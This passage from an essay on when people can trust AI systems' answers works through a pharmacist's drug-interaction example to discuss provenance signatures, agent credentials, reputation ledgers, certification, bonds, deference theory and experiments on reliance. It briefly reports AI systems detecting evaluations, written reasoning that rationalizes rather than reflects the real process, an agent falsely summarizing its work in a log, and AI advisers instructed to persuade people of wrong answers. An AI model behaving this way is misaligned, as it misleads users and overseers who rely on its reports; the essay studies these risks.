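Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind and Google Research, make the fullest proposal of this kind for AI in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They focus on AI systems that pursue questions without constant human direction and shape what people know. They want these systems to be competent, falsifiable and "epistemically virtuous".

Marchal and colleagues want experts to agree on minimum standards of competence for each field and to supervise the tests before developers release a system widely. Besides scoring well on a fixed set of questions, the system should be able to tell an established fact from an inference, an opinion or a guess, and to explain why experts disagree. It should also keep up with events, so if it learns that a regulator has withdrawn a drug, it should revise everything it says that depended on the drug being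 available.

A falsifiable system states its claims so that other people can prove them wrong. When asked, it gives its evidence, the tools it used, how it weighed conflicting studies and what would change its conclusion. A virtuous system is truthful, honest about the limits of its knowledge and ready to revise its beliefs. Marchal and colleagues judge these virtues by behaviour and leave aside whether the system has anything like a human character.

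Marchal and colleagues expect the evaluation of competence to change once AI systems outperform people in important fields. Evaluators can mark an answer right or wrong only if they can find out the truth. When they cannot, the researchers say, evaluators will have to judge the process instead, by asking whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent.

This is a sensible fallback, but it gives weaker grounds for trust than it may seem to. A false theory can be plausible and perfectly consistent, and a testable claim is safer only if somebody runs the test. The reasoning that a model writes out may also be a rationalization, as Marchal and colleagues acknowledge, rather than the process that produced its answer. They hope that interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computations, will one day let auditors see how the model weighed the evidence, though they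 warn that the methods may not work on the largest models. Even then, evaluators could learn whether good-looking reasoning leads to true answers only from questions whose answers people had checked.

Marchal and colleagues also want to strengthen the society around these systems. Schools would teach pupils to question AI outputs. Governments and private funders would support librarians, editors and journalists. Libraries and universities would maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of material that people have vetted. The pharmacist's drug reference is a small example. The public would help decide how much error is acceptable in fields such as medicine, and a public log would record important model updates and retractions of false outputs. The rest of the plan is technical, mostly ways to record where a statement came from.

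### Following one answer to the counter

Suppose the pharmacist asks her AI assistant whether two drugs are safe together. The assistant passes the question to a drug-information company's AI agent, which reads a trial report on a journal's website and replies that the drugs are safe. The assistant shows her this reply, which is wrong because the company's agent overlooked a warning about patients with kidney disease. The pharmacist might have several kinds of signal about whether to trust the reply.

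| Signal | Who issues it | What it attests | What she can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed provenance chain | The journal, the drug-information company and the assistant's vendor | Who produced each piece of text | Nobody altered the report or the reply on the way to her |
| Agent credential | The agent's developer or an identity service | The agent's owner, model version and permissions | Whether published test scores are for this version |
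| Interaction log | The companies running the two agents | What one agent asked and what the other replied | Where a mistake may have crept in |
| Reputation record | Earlier customers | How they judged the agent's past work | How often similar answers satisfied people |
| Certificate | An independent assessor | That the system met a standard | That it is probably above some minimum, if the standard is relevant |
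| Bond, liability or insurance | The company, the law or an insurer | Who pays if the answer does harm | That somebody loses money on errors that come to light |

The journal signs its trial report by using a secret key to compute a short code from the exact text. Anyone can test the code with the journal's public key, and the test fails if even one character has changed. The drug-information company and the assistant's vendor sign their replies the same way, which gives the pharmacist a chain of signatures leading back to the journal.

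Every signature in this chain is valid, but the answer is still wrong. A valid signature shows that somebody with the right key signed a statement, which indicates where it came from but not whether it is true. Marchal and colleagues concede the same kind of limit for their technical proposals in general, which mainly reveal who generated a piece of content and cannot guarantee that the agent behind it deserves trust.

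Knowing the origin is still useful. If a third agent also calls the drugs safe, its provenance chain might show that it read the same trial report, so its agreement adds little evidence. The same is true of the two accusers in TsviBT's example, who were both repeating what Eve had told them. The pharmacist can also use the chain to find the report, which contains the kidney warning, and read it if she has time.

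Present tools do much less than this. Marchal and colleagues say they mainly indicate whether content is AI-generated, which is a poor guide to whether it is true. C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed history to a file, is gaining support but is far from universal. Until most publishers use such a standard, a missing signature means very little, yet people could point to it to cast doubt on genuine material. A complete record of who wrote what would also help anyone who wanted to spy on writers, so Marchal and colleagues want designers to build in privacy protections.

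An agent credential is a signed identity document for a piece of software. It can list the agent's owner, the model it runs on, the main data used to train that model, and what the owner has authorized the agent to do. This would solve one of the pharmacist's earlier problems, because if a vendor replaced its model overnight, the credential would change and she would know that last month's test scores were for a different system. But she would not know from the credential whether the new model was better or worse.

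Logs would help most after something had gone wrong. In the version that Marchal and colleagues describe, a permanent record holds the assistant's exact question, its credential and its purpose, as well as the second agent's signed reply and a summary of how it reached its answer. An investigator could use the log to find out whether the assistant had failed to mention the customer's kidney disease or the second agent had ignored it. No one can change an entry later, but it may have been false from the start. For example, the second agent might claim in its summary that it had considered all the warnings in the report when it had not.

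If two agents with good credentials disagree, Marchal and colleagues suggest having a third examine both logs and decide. The third agent would need to be good at noticing the kind of mistake in dispute, but AI models often make the same errors, which makes this less likely.

### Public reputation and private trust

The pharmacist's assistant, not the pharmacist, chose the drug-information company's agent, and it needed some basis for the choice. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose rules for cases like this, where one agent hands part of a task to another. They distinguish reputation, an agent's public and verifiable history, from trust, which is private and depends on the task. An agent's reputation could be good enough for a question about two common painkillers but not for one about a newborn's dose. Two pharmacists could look at the same record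 and reasonably set different thresholds.

One way to keep such a record is in a ledger that nobody can alter. Each finished task adds an entry recording whether the agent succeeded and met its deadline, and how the customer rated the result. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could inflate its record by accepting only easy tasks. They suggest replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a particular skill, such as translating legal documents. A pharmacist's assistant could then look for an agent with a credential for rare drug combinations from a body it recognized. This is a practical answer to the reference-class problem, although somebody still has to choose the categories.

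People can also attack the records directly. One person might create hundreds of fake agents to praise his real one, or hire a competitor's agent and falsely report that it failed. Signatures help little, because the fake agents can sign their reviews too.

A more basic weakness is that customers can record only the errors they discover. Suppose the company's agent gets five answers in every hundred wrong, but customers discover only one in ten of those errors. Its record will show one error in 200 answers, a tenth of the true rate, even if the ledger is tamper-proof and every entry is honest. Reputation works best when people find out afterwards whether an answer was right, and a pharmacist seldom does.

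Tomašev and colleagues believe that reputation will give agents an economic incentive to be truthful, since agents with a bad reputation would lose future work. Today's agents may not care about future work, but their owners do. Even if nobody responded to the incentive, customers would move away from agents with bad records, so people would get better answers on average.

The customer often has no contract with whoever did the work. The pharmacist deals with her assistant's vendor, which deals with the drug-information company, which might have hired another agent to read the trial report. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each party check the work of the one it hired and sign a statement that it has done so. The assistant would then verify the company's work and the signed evidence that the company had checked its subcontractor, without monitoring the subcontractor itself. Because the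 assistant would rely on the company's ability to check, they also suggest that an outside body certify the company's checking procedures. Hardwig would recognize this chain of people vouching for one another, which is sound only if one of them read the report properly.

### Certificates that buyers can compare

Certification would have specialists do most of this work. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for certification on George Akerlof's economic argument about used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones will not pay extra for a good one. Sellers of good cars then cannot recover their costs, so they have a reason to lower their standards or leave the market. An AI vendor that pays for thorough safety testing is in a similar position if its customers see only the same claims that every other vendor makes.

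Investors also seem to have this difficulty. In a 2026 survey of 56 people working in venture capital, 73 percent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

Vendors could simply publish their systems' weaknesses. But Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that an honest vendor would be handing a list of its faults to competitors and to people who might sue it, while a vendor that kept quiet would pay no such price. Nobody would have verified the disclosures either. An independent certificate could reward the honest vendor, provided that it met five requirements:

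- The results are standardized, so that buyers can compare one system with another.
- Assessors examine the system as people actually use it, over its whole life, and not just the model before release.
- They measure the good it does as well as the harm it avoids.
- The assessors have no conflict of interest with the AI industry.
- The result is simple enough to influence what people buy, insure or invest in.

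The second requirement matters a great deal to the pharmacist, because a model could pass every test of its medical knowledge and then reach her through an interface that cuts off long answers, including the warning at the end. For the third, Papakonstantinou and colleagues would ask for evidence of benefit, such as improvements in patients' health or access to care. This is more unusual, since most assurance schemes assess whether a system is safe enough, and a useless system could pass.

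Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing schemes, including the EU's AI Act, a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk and an international standard for how companies manage AI. None required evidence of benefit. They judged that six gave the market no signal and that only one, a consumer label developed by the Swiss Digital Initiative, gave a strong one. The ratings are their own, based on desk research, and support a proposal they were already making. Even without these ratings, it is clear that certifying a company's procedures is different from certifying its results. From the first kind of certificate, the pharmacist might learn that the drug-information company has a process for reviewing errors, but she would rather know how often its agent misses a kidney warning.

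Papakonstantinou and colleagues borrow much of their design from other industries. LEED, a rating system for green buildings, has four levels and awards partial credit, so a building can be certified without excelling in every respect. An AI system could similarly start at a low level and move up as evidence accumulated. With partial credit, however, a system might earn its points for transparency and still be poor on rare drug combinations, so the pharmacist would need the separate scores as well as the overall level.

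Another model is SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies protect customers' data. No law requires it, but it became practically compulsory once large customers refused to buy from companies without it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues hope that buyers of AI will do the same, but they accept that a certificate will change little if buyers care more about price and convenience. They also recognize that industry could capture the certifiers and that some AI systems can tell when someone is testing them. We need evidence to know how well audits and certificates pick out the better systems, because the argument from used cars does not settle it.

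### Bonds, liability and insurance

Another way to vouch for a system is to put money behind it. Tomašev and colleagues describe an arrangement that would work as follows:

1. Before starting a task, the agent's side deposits a bond with a neutral party.
2. After the agent delivers its answer, the customer has a fixed period in which to challenge it, and must post a matching bond to do so.
3. If nobody challenges the answer, everyone treats it as correct and the agent's side gets its bond back.
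4. If someone does, and software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides whether the agent's side forfeits its bond.

The harder errors are to find, the larger the bond has to be. Suppose the drug-information company could save a dollar per answer by skipping a check, but five more answers in every hundred would then be wrong. If customers again discovered one wrong answer in ten, the company would forfeit one extra bond for every 200 answers. Apart from any harm to its reputation, it would profit from skipping the check unless the bond on each answer was more than $200. Few companies would risk that much on a question that might earn them a few cents.

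Timing is a problem too, because the customer's kidneys might fail months after the period for challenges had closed. Tomašev and colleagues propose lowering the agent's reputation in that case, but the company would keep its bond. They also mention a way to settle what is true that takes fewer resources, in which several agents answer the same question and those in the majority share a reward. If most of them missed the kidney warning, any agent that noticed it would get no reward.

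Liability can apply to errors that come to light later. Under the scheme Tomašev and colleagues propose, it follows the contracts, so nobody could escape it by blaming a subcontractor. The pharmacist could hold the assistant's vendor responsible, the vendor could claim from the drug-information company, and that company could claim from any agent it had hired. Courts have already made a company pay for what its chatbot said and punished lawyers for what their chatbots invented, but those cases involved a single company or firm, and responsibility would be harder to trace through a longer chain. Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding a human to the chain just to take the blame.

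An insurer that covers the company's mistakes will lose money if it underestimates them, so it has a financial reason to ask for error rates, and it may have the expertise to understand them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to influence what insurers charge. A low premium would be a useful sign that the insurer expected few claims. But the pharmacist cares about errors, and the insurer might expect few claims because patients rarely discover what harmed them.

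### What exists now

The most prominent American arrangement is a voluntary accord on AI safety that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The following month, the task force responsible for the accord told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

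The accord had no deadlines until officials and the companies agreed on some at a December 3 meeting (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord is nonbinding, and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that it sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

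If the companies keep to the schedule, outsiders will examine the models behind many of the products people use. That is a real change, but the pharmacist could infer little from it about how well a model handles drug interactions. The auditors assess the models' safety, and they could be satisfied with a model that often overlooks kidney warnings. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, whereas Papakonstantinou and colleagues want assessors with no conflict of interest.

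The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and monitor their systems after release, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues explained in July 2026. They expected similar duties to apply to "high-risk" systems from August 2026, but the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, so they may take effect later. A dedicated drug-interaction checker might count as high-risk if regulators treat it as a medical device, but a general chatbot probably would not, even though many people will ask it about drugs.

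Among American states, Connecticut has come closest to the kind of certification that Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose. In June 2026 Governor Ned Lamont signed HB 5222, which creates a pilot programme for "independent verification organizations". These bodies will assess whether AI systems meet safety and governance objectives that the state defines. A pass could give a pharmacist some reason to trust a system's answers if those objectives include accuracy on questions like hers and the assessors test the version she uses.

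## How much weight an AI's word should get, and how much people give it

A customer is about to start a second medicine, and the pharmacist doubts that he can safely take it with the first. From what she knows, she puts the chance that the pair is safe at 30 percent. Her AI system, which answers 90 percent of such questions correctly, says that it is safe. Goldman's novice had to work out which expert to believe, but the pharmacist has already decided that her system is good. She still has to decide whether to set her own doubts aside and believe the system or weigh them against its answer.

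### Replacing one's own reasons

In the 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that when a person recognizes someone as an authority on a question, the authority's belief should replace the person's own reasons, not just add to them. Zagzebski models this replacement, called preemption, on Joseph Raz's account of political authority, in which a legitimate order replaces a citizen's own reasons for acting. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) explains that the aim was to defend belief on authority, including the authority of institutions such as the Catholic Church, against the modern assumption that each person is the final authority over herself. Zagzebski allows that an object can also be an authority, so the view extends fairly easily to AI.

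The main argument for preemption is that if a source is right more often than the pharmacist, she will make the fewest mistakes by copying it. Suppose she is right about 70 percent of drug pairs, the system is right about 90 percent, and her errors are unrelated to the system's. Out of 100 pairs, they will disagree on 34. The system will be right about 27 of those, and she will be right about the other 7. If she always follows the system, she gets 90 pairs right. If she settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, she gets only 80. To get more than 90 right, she would need some way to tell when to overrule the system.

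### Seventy-nine percent or ninety

The track-record argument shows which answer the pharmacist should pick, but not how confident she should be in it. Preemption tells her to be 90 percent confident that the pair is safe, because that is how often the system is right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a lower figure. Suppose the system calls 90 percent of safe pairs safe and 10 percent of unsafe pairs safe. Then the probability that this pair is safe is

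(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34,

or about 79 percent.

The system's 90 percent accuracy is an average over all its answers. It is right about 95 percent of the time when the pharmacist agrees with it and 79 percent of the time (27 cases in 34) when she disagrees, as she does here. Whether she uses 90 percent or 79, she should think that the pair is probably safe. But at 79 percent the risk of harm is about twice as high, which might be enough to make her telephone the customer's doctor. If she had initially put the chance that the pair was safe at 5 percent instead of 30, Bayes' rule would have raised it only to 32 percent, and she should still have thought that the pair was probably unsafe.

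However, this calculation assumes the system has not already used her evidence. Constantin and Grundmann, in an article also called *Epistemic Authority*, defend a limited form of preemption by denying that assumption. They argue that when a layperson learns what an authority believes, she typically also gains reason to think the authority reached that belief by evaluating her evidence better than she could. In that case, they say, she should stop relying on the evidence directly.

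The right figure therefore depends on where the pharmacist's doubt came from. Suppose it came from a published report of two patients who fell ill on the same pair of drugs. If the system had read the report and weighed it properly, she should go with 90 percent, because lowering the figure to 79 would count the report twice. But suppose the customer told her he had fainted the last time he took the two drugs together, and she did not type this in. The system could not have used it, so she should go with 79. Philosophers ask whether the authority's verdict "screens off" her reasons, meaning that once she knows the verdict, her own reasons make no further difference to how likely the claim is. Often the system will have used only some of what she knows, and the right figure will lie in between.

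### Lange's four exceptions

Critics of preemption have mostly looked for cases where it gives absurd advice. *Preemptive Authority* discusses verdicts so outrageous that a layperson can see they are false. If the system told the pharmacist that a standard tablet of a common painkiller weighs a kilogram, she should not believe it. Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) raises a problem about cases where the layperson and the authority already agree. If the pharmacist had been 70 percent confident that the pair was safe, on evidence the system had not seen, its agreement should raise her confidence to about 95 percent. Under preemption, she would disregard her own good reasons and be only 90 percent confident.

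Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises a more worrying objection to preemption. An expert who wants to exploit people benefits when they stop consulting their own reasons, which might have warned them. Lackey's earlier *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* concludes that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a weaker version of preemption that lets people disagree with authorities in a limited range of cases.

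Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that the objections are stronger when the authority is a machine. People who know that a system has an excellent record may wrongly assume that it has already taken into account whatever they know. AI systems can also shape what people read, which makes a bad authority harder to notice. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis may be left with no reasons at all. Lange adds that machines show no hesitation or self-doubt. That was truer of diagnostic software than it is of chatbots, which now often write out their reasoning, including doubts. However, what they write may not reflect how they reached the answer.

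Lange's alternative is a "total evidence" view, on which an AI system's output is one reason among others, though often a weighty one. In practice this becomes a rule. The user defers to a system with a well-established advantage over her unless at least one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
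- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last condition separates the two versions of the pharmacist's case. The customer's fainting would meet it, but the published report would not, so in that case she would defer to the system. Lange's rule therefore matches Bayes' rule on when her own evidence should count. Lange's rule leaves open how much that evidence should count, since "withhold or revisit" could mean anything from a slight loss of confidence to ignoring the system. Lange suggests that she could also give the system her evidence and ask it again.

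Lange also thinks that experts who keep looking for exceptions are less likely to lose their skills, and that their judgment gives a reason for human oversight that does not depend on moral or political values. The view also explains why it can be reasonable to distrust a system that has not proved itself. Lange accepts that few current systems would qualify as authorities, because an authority needs sustained accuracy, regular checks and some way for users to detect the exceptions. Medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical trials come close.

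### How people respond to an adviser's record

The second condition requires users to notice when a system keeps making errors. The best recent evidence on whether they do comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Jones, Wong and colleagues ran four experiments for the paper and published their hypotheses and analysis plans beforehand.

Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if the two were the same size. People did about as well as if they had guessed. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser over text messages, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was an AI model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending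 on the group, it argued for the correct answer on all of the first four questions, half of them or none. On the fifth question it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer.

Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The third experiment randomly assigned participants either to learn the answers or not, and the fourth compared AI advisers with human ones.

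| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Switched: adviser always right before | Switched: right half the time | Switched: always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Their surest correct answer | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Their surest correct answer | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | One they were confident of | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
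| 4, human adviser | One they were confident of | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

People learned to follow the good adviser more than the bad one when they got feedback, but without feedback the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38 and 48 percent in the third experiment could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that people preferred the bad adviser, but they did not avoid it either. Even with feedback, people only partly learned to discount a bad adviser. In the first experiment, people who had just watched an adviser get all four questions wrong, and had rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, still followed it 61 percent of the time on a question they were unsure of. Random switching would have produced about 40 percent.

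The third experiment's figures are easy to misread because the fifth question was always one the participant had answered correctly, so the adviser was arguing for a wrong answer. The 67 percent are people whom an adviser with a perfect record talked out of a correct answer. They had given that answer with about 95 percent confidence on average. They had learned from the adviser's record to trust it, as one would hope, and that trust led them to the wrong answer.

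The third experiment also tested an adviser that sent a one-line message naming an answer, without an argument. With feedback, 25 percent of people followed it if it had been right before and 6 percent if it had been wrong. Conversation was much more persuasive overall, but the adviser's past record did not have a reliably larger effect in conversation than with the one-line message. Participants may have learned how good a clue the adviser's answer was without developing anything like a relationship with it.

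Trust started high and fell only when feedback revealed errors, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and come to trust a good adviser. In the fourth experiment, when people disagreed with the adviser on the very first question, they switched to the AI's answer 83 percent of the time and to a human's 50 percent of the time. Over all the questions, including those where the adviser agreed with them, they ended up with the AI's answer 83 percent of the time and the human's 65 percent. A good record greatly increased the AI's influence but made no significant difference to the human's.

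The human advisers were other participants, who had no special knowledge and had to argue for whichever answer the researchers gave them, so this result does not show that people would prefer an AI system to a knowledgeable colleague. When defending correct answers, the human advisers made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the AI. One told a partner that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. People may have discounted the human advisers' good record because their explanations were so poor.

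### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

People could manage without feedback if false claims were noticeably harder to defend than true ones, as supporters of debate between AI systems hope they are. Jones and colleagues found that true claims had only a limited advantage. In the first two experiments, AI advisers were no more persuasive on the fifth question when they argued for the correct answer than when they argued for a wrong one. In the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65 percent of the time with true answers and 33 percent with false ones. AI advisers succeeded 78 percent of the time with true answers and 63 percent with false ones, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

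Across all four experiments combined, the AI was more persuasive when it argued for the truth, by about 1 percentage point among people who had started out 50 percent confident and about 17 points among those who had started out 90 percent confident. People who already know the answer can therefore resist a false argument to some extent, but they are not the ones who most need an adviser. Resisting false claims also did not make people warier of the adviser. In the third experiment, when participants without feedback had disagreed with the adviser on an early question, they then sided with it 81 percent of the time if it was right and 48 percent if it was wrong. By the fifth question, those with the bad adviser trusted it as much as those with the good adviser trusted theirs.

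People who rated themselves more knowledgeable in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others, but people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so it may not have been the cause.

### Whether they were wrong to switch

The participants had good reason to doubt their own answers, so switching to the adviser's was not necessarily gullible. Across the experiments, 45 percent of the answers they gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. Suppose a participant knew this about her own confident answers and also thought that AI systems were right about nine such questions in ten. If the adviser disagreed with her, she should have put the chance that it was right at about 88 percent, by Bayes' rule, and switched. A participant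 without feedback had little reason to think that this adviser was unusually bad.

Even so, her trust would not have been warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' causal sense. Jones and colleagues nearly ran the test that definition suggests, by varying how good the adviser was and measuring how much people relied on it. Reliance fell sharply with a worse adviser when people received feedback, but did not fall at all when they received none. So the users' general attitude to AI may have been reasonable, but it did not protect them from a bad system.

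The experiments exaggerate the problem in some ways. Participants had no money at stake and were told not to look anything up, whereas the pharmacist has a drug reference and a professional reason to use it. The advisers were trying to persuade, and the bad ones were always wrong, but ordinary systems mostly make mistakes by accident. Each experiment used a single model, either GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, or GPT-5. The researchers measured beliefs only right after each conversation, and five short conversations are a poor substitute for months of use. The first three experiments relied on undergraduates at one American university. The fourth recruited a broader group of American adults online, but all of them received feedback, so the finding that people fail to adjust without feedback comes only from students.

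Real-world feedback can also fall between the two extremes that Jones and colleagues tested. A customer might mention that he felt ill, or a colleague might question an answer. Earlier studies found that people could sometimes judge a human adviser's quality without being told the right answers, for instance when the adviser guessed a date that was plainly off by centuries. That would be harder with two-option questions, where a wrong answer never looks wildly wrong.

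### Explanations

Even if users can't learn from outcomes which systems to trust, a system might help them by explaining its answers. Researchers usually judge such help by whether it improves "appropriate reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses this term to mean being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. An explanation that only makes people agree more often will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

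Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found roughly this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the system's overall verdict. Others also saw an explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, or all of these. Participants who saw only the overall verdict followed correct advice 68 percent of the time and overruled incorrect advice 44 percent of the time. Those who saw everything followed correct advice more often, 77 percent of the time, but overruled incorrect advice only 35 percent of the time. They made more correct decisions overall, but only because they agreed with the system more and it was usually right.

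The separate verdicts were supposed to help people notice doubtful cases, but participants were more likely to follow the AI when the two verdicts agreed and ignored conflicts between them. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate either way, so ignoring the conflicts did no harm in this experiment, but participants were wrong to treat agreement as evidence that the AI was right.

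Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants became more confident after reading an explanation, but they did no better than they had with the AI's prediction alone. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found the same with explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use, but their judges were AI models standing in for human readers, so this is weak evidence about people. The presence of text seemed to matter more than its content, and explanations made it harder for the judges to spot forecasts based on abnormal data.

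Explanations disappoint partly because readers often miss what an explanation leaves out. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one moral scenario each, with a picture, an AI model's verdict and its step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had planted an error in some of the explanations and asked everyone whether the reasoning contained one. People reported an error in 69 percent of explanations with a contradiction and 66 percent of those with an invented detail, but in only 39 percent of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 16 percent of explanations that had none, so the share of omissions they actually noticed may be even lower. A confident tone made people less likely to report errors but had no effect on how much they said they trusted the system.

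Moral scenarios are a hard test because readers may disagree about which steps are important. But ordinary use is harder in one respect, because nobody asks users whether the explanation contains a mistake. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common error in the reasoning that models produced on their own.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, would discourage asking models to give users reasons at all. They argue that step-by-step reasoning makes a system look like a mind with superior knowledge, which invites people to let its verdict replace their own judgment. They offer no new experiments, and other evidence suggests their advice goes too far. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent. An earlier experiment,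 described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people over-relied less when an answer cited sources or when a faulty explanation contradicted itself.

Citations and visible contradictions help, perhaps because they give readers something to check, whereas a fluent argument mostly gives them more reasons to agree. But a citation helps less if readers never open it, and Lack and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 1 percent of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to a source.

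### Confidence displays

A system could also state its confidence, which helps if that confidence tends to be higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones. But models do not assess their own answers very well. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that every model tested was better calibrated about answers presented as the user's than about answers presented as its own.

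People don't make much use of the displays either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested three displays of a model's uncertainty that differed in how much detail they gave. Two of them made participants less confident in their own final answers, by up to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. People were already more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong, and none of the displays detectably widened that gap. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also describes an experiment with 400 people on logic puzzles and numerical estimates. A permanent warning, highlighting of uncertain words and a format that only hinted at the answer each reduced over-reliance in some conditions, but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after relying on the system badly.

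Not all the results are discouraging. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that confidence was only a weak predictor of whether people switched to the AI's answer, but it also cites a 2020 medical study in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when they could see the AI's confidence. Confidence displays may well work better where the figures are good and users are trained to read them.

### Who can apply the exceptions

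Lange's rule improves on preemption only if users can recognize the exceptions. When there are two possible answers, overruling a system improves accuracy only if the system is wrong in more than half of the cases where the user overrules it. Participants in the used-car experiment overruled the AI on 30.5 percent of cars, and it was wrong about just under a third of those. That is slightly better than overruling it at random, since it was wrong about a quarter of all the cars, but well short of half. Even the best-informed group made the right decision only 67 percent of the time, compared with the 75 percent they would have scored by always agreeing with the AI.

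Preemption would therefore have been the better policy for people like these, but disastrous with the bad adviser in Jones and colleagues' experiments. A user who can't spot exceptions has to know beforehand that the system deserves to be treated as an authority, and most of the evidence for that has to come from other people.

The exceptions are hard to spot. Without feedback, participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments did not become warier of an adviser that was wrong every time, so ordinary users will probably not notice one that is wrong one time in ten. Users also may not know where a system's validated area ends, because its abilities are so uneven. They can ask a second system, but the two may agree only because they share an error. Users who have evidence that the system did not use must notice that it is missing from the answer, and omissions are the errors that Park and colleagues'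 participants were worst at finding. The pharmacist has an advantage here because she knows what the customer told her and what she typed in. She does not need an explanation to know that the system had no information about his fainting.

A defender of the total evidence view could reply that the norm is still correct and that designers can apply it for users. A developer can test where a system is reliable and make it decline questions outside that area. The developer can also collect error reports from thousands of pharmacies and find patterns that no single pharmacist would see. It can run a second model and show the user when the two disagree, though it would also have to tell her how significant the disagreement is. This reply fits Lange's own requirement that systems help users detect the exceptions.

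Users may respond to an AI that sometimes withholds advice in ways its designers do not expect. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people a series of personal finance decisions and no feedback. One group had an AI that advised on every decision. The other group's AI sometimes replied "No advice available", and the instructions explained that it gave advice when its input was likely to be useful. On the last two decisions, both groups received the same sound advice. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53 percent of those with the selective AI took the advice, compared with 38 percent of those whose AI always advised. Among everyone else, the figures were 68 percent with the selective AI and 73 percent with the one that always advised, a difference that could be due to chance.

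Wolczynski and colleagues withheld the AI's advice at random, so whether it gave advice was unrelated to how reliable it was. Self-rated experts still became more willing to follow the advice. This looks like an improvement for overconfident experts, but if a developer chose badly which questions its system should decline, experts might trust the remaining answers more without better reason to.

Designers can do less about evidence that only the user has, but they can make the system ask for it. Before answering, the pharmacist's system could ask whether the customer had ever taken the two drugs together and what had happened. The pharmacist would type that he had fainted. If the system still said the pair was safe, and its 90 percent record came from cases where it had this kind of information, she could reasonably be 90 percent confident rather than 79.

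## What checking costs, and how much can safely go unchecked

A pharmacist who is 90 percent confident in an answer should expect such answers to be wrong one time in ten. She can reduce the risk by calling the customer's doctor or reading the trial reports, but she cannot do that for every answer and still serve her customers. As AI systems answer more questions for less money, people may only have time to check a shrinking share of the answers.

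### Cheap answers and expensive checks

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model this as a race between two costs. The cost of automating a task depends on how complex the task is, and it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow:

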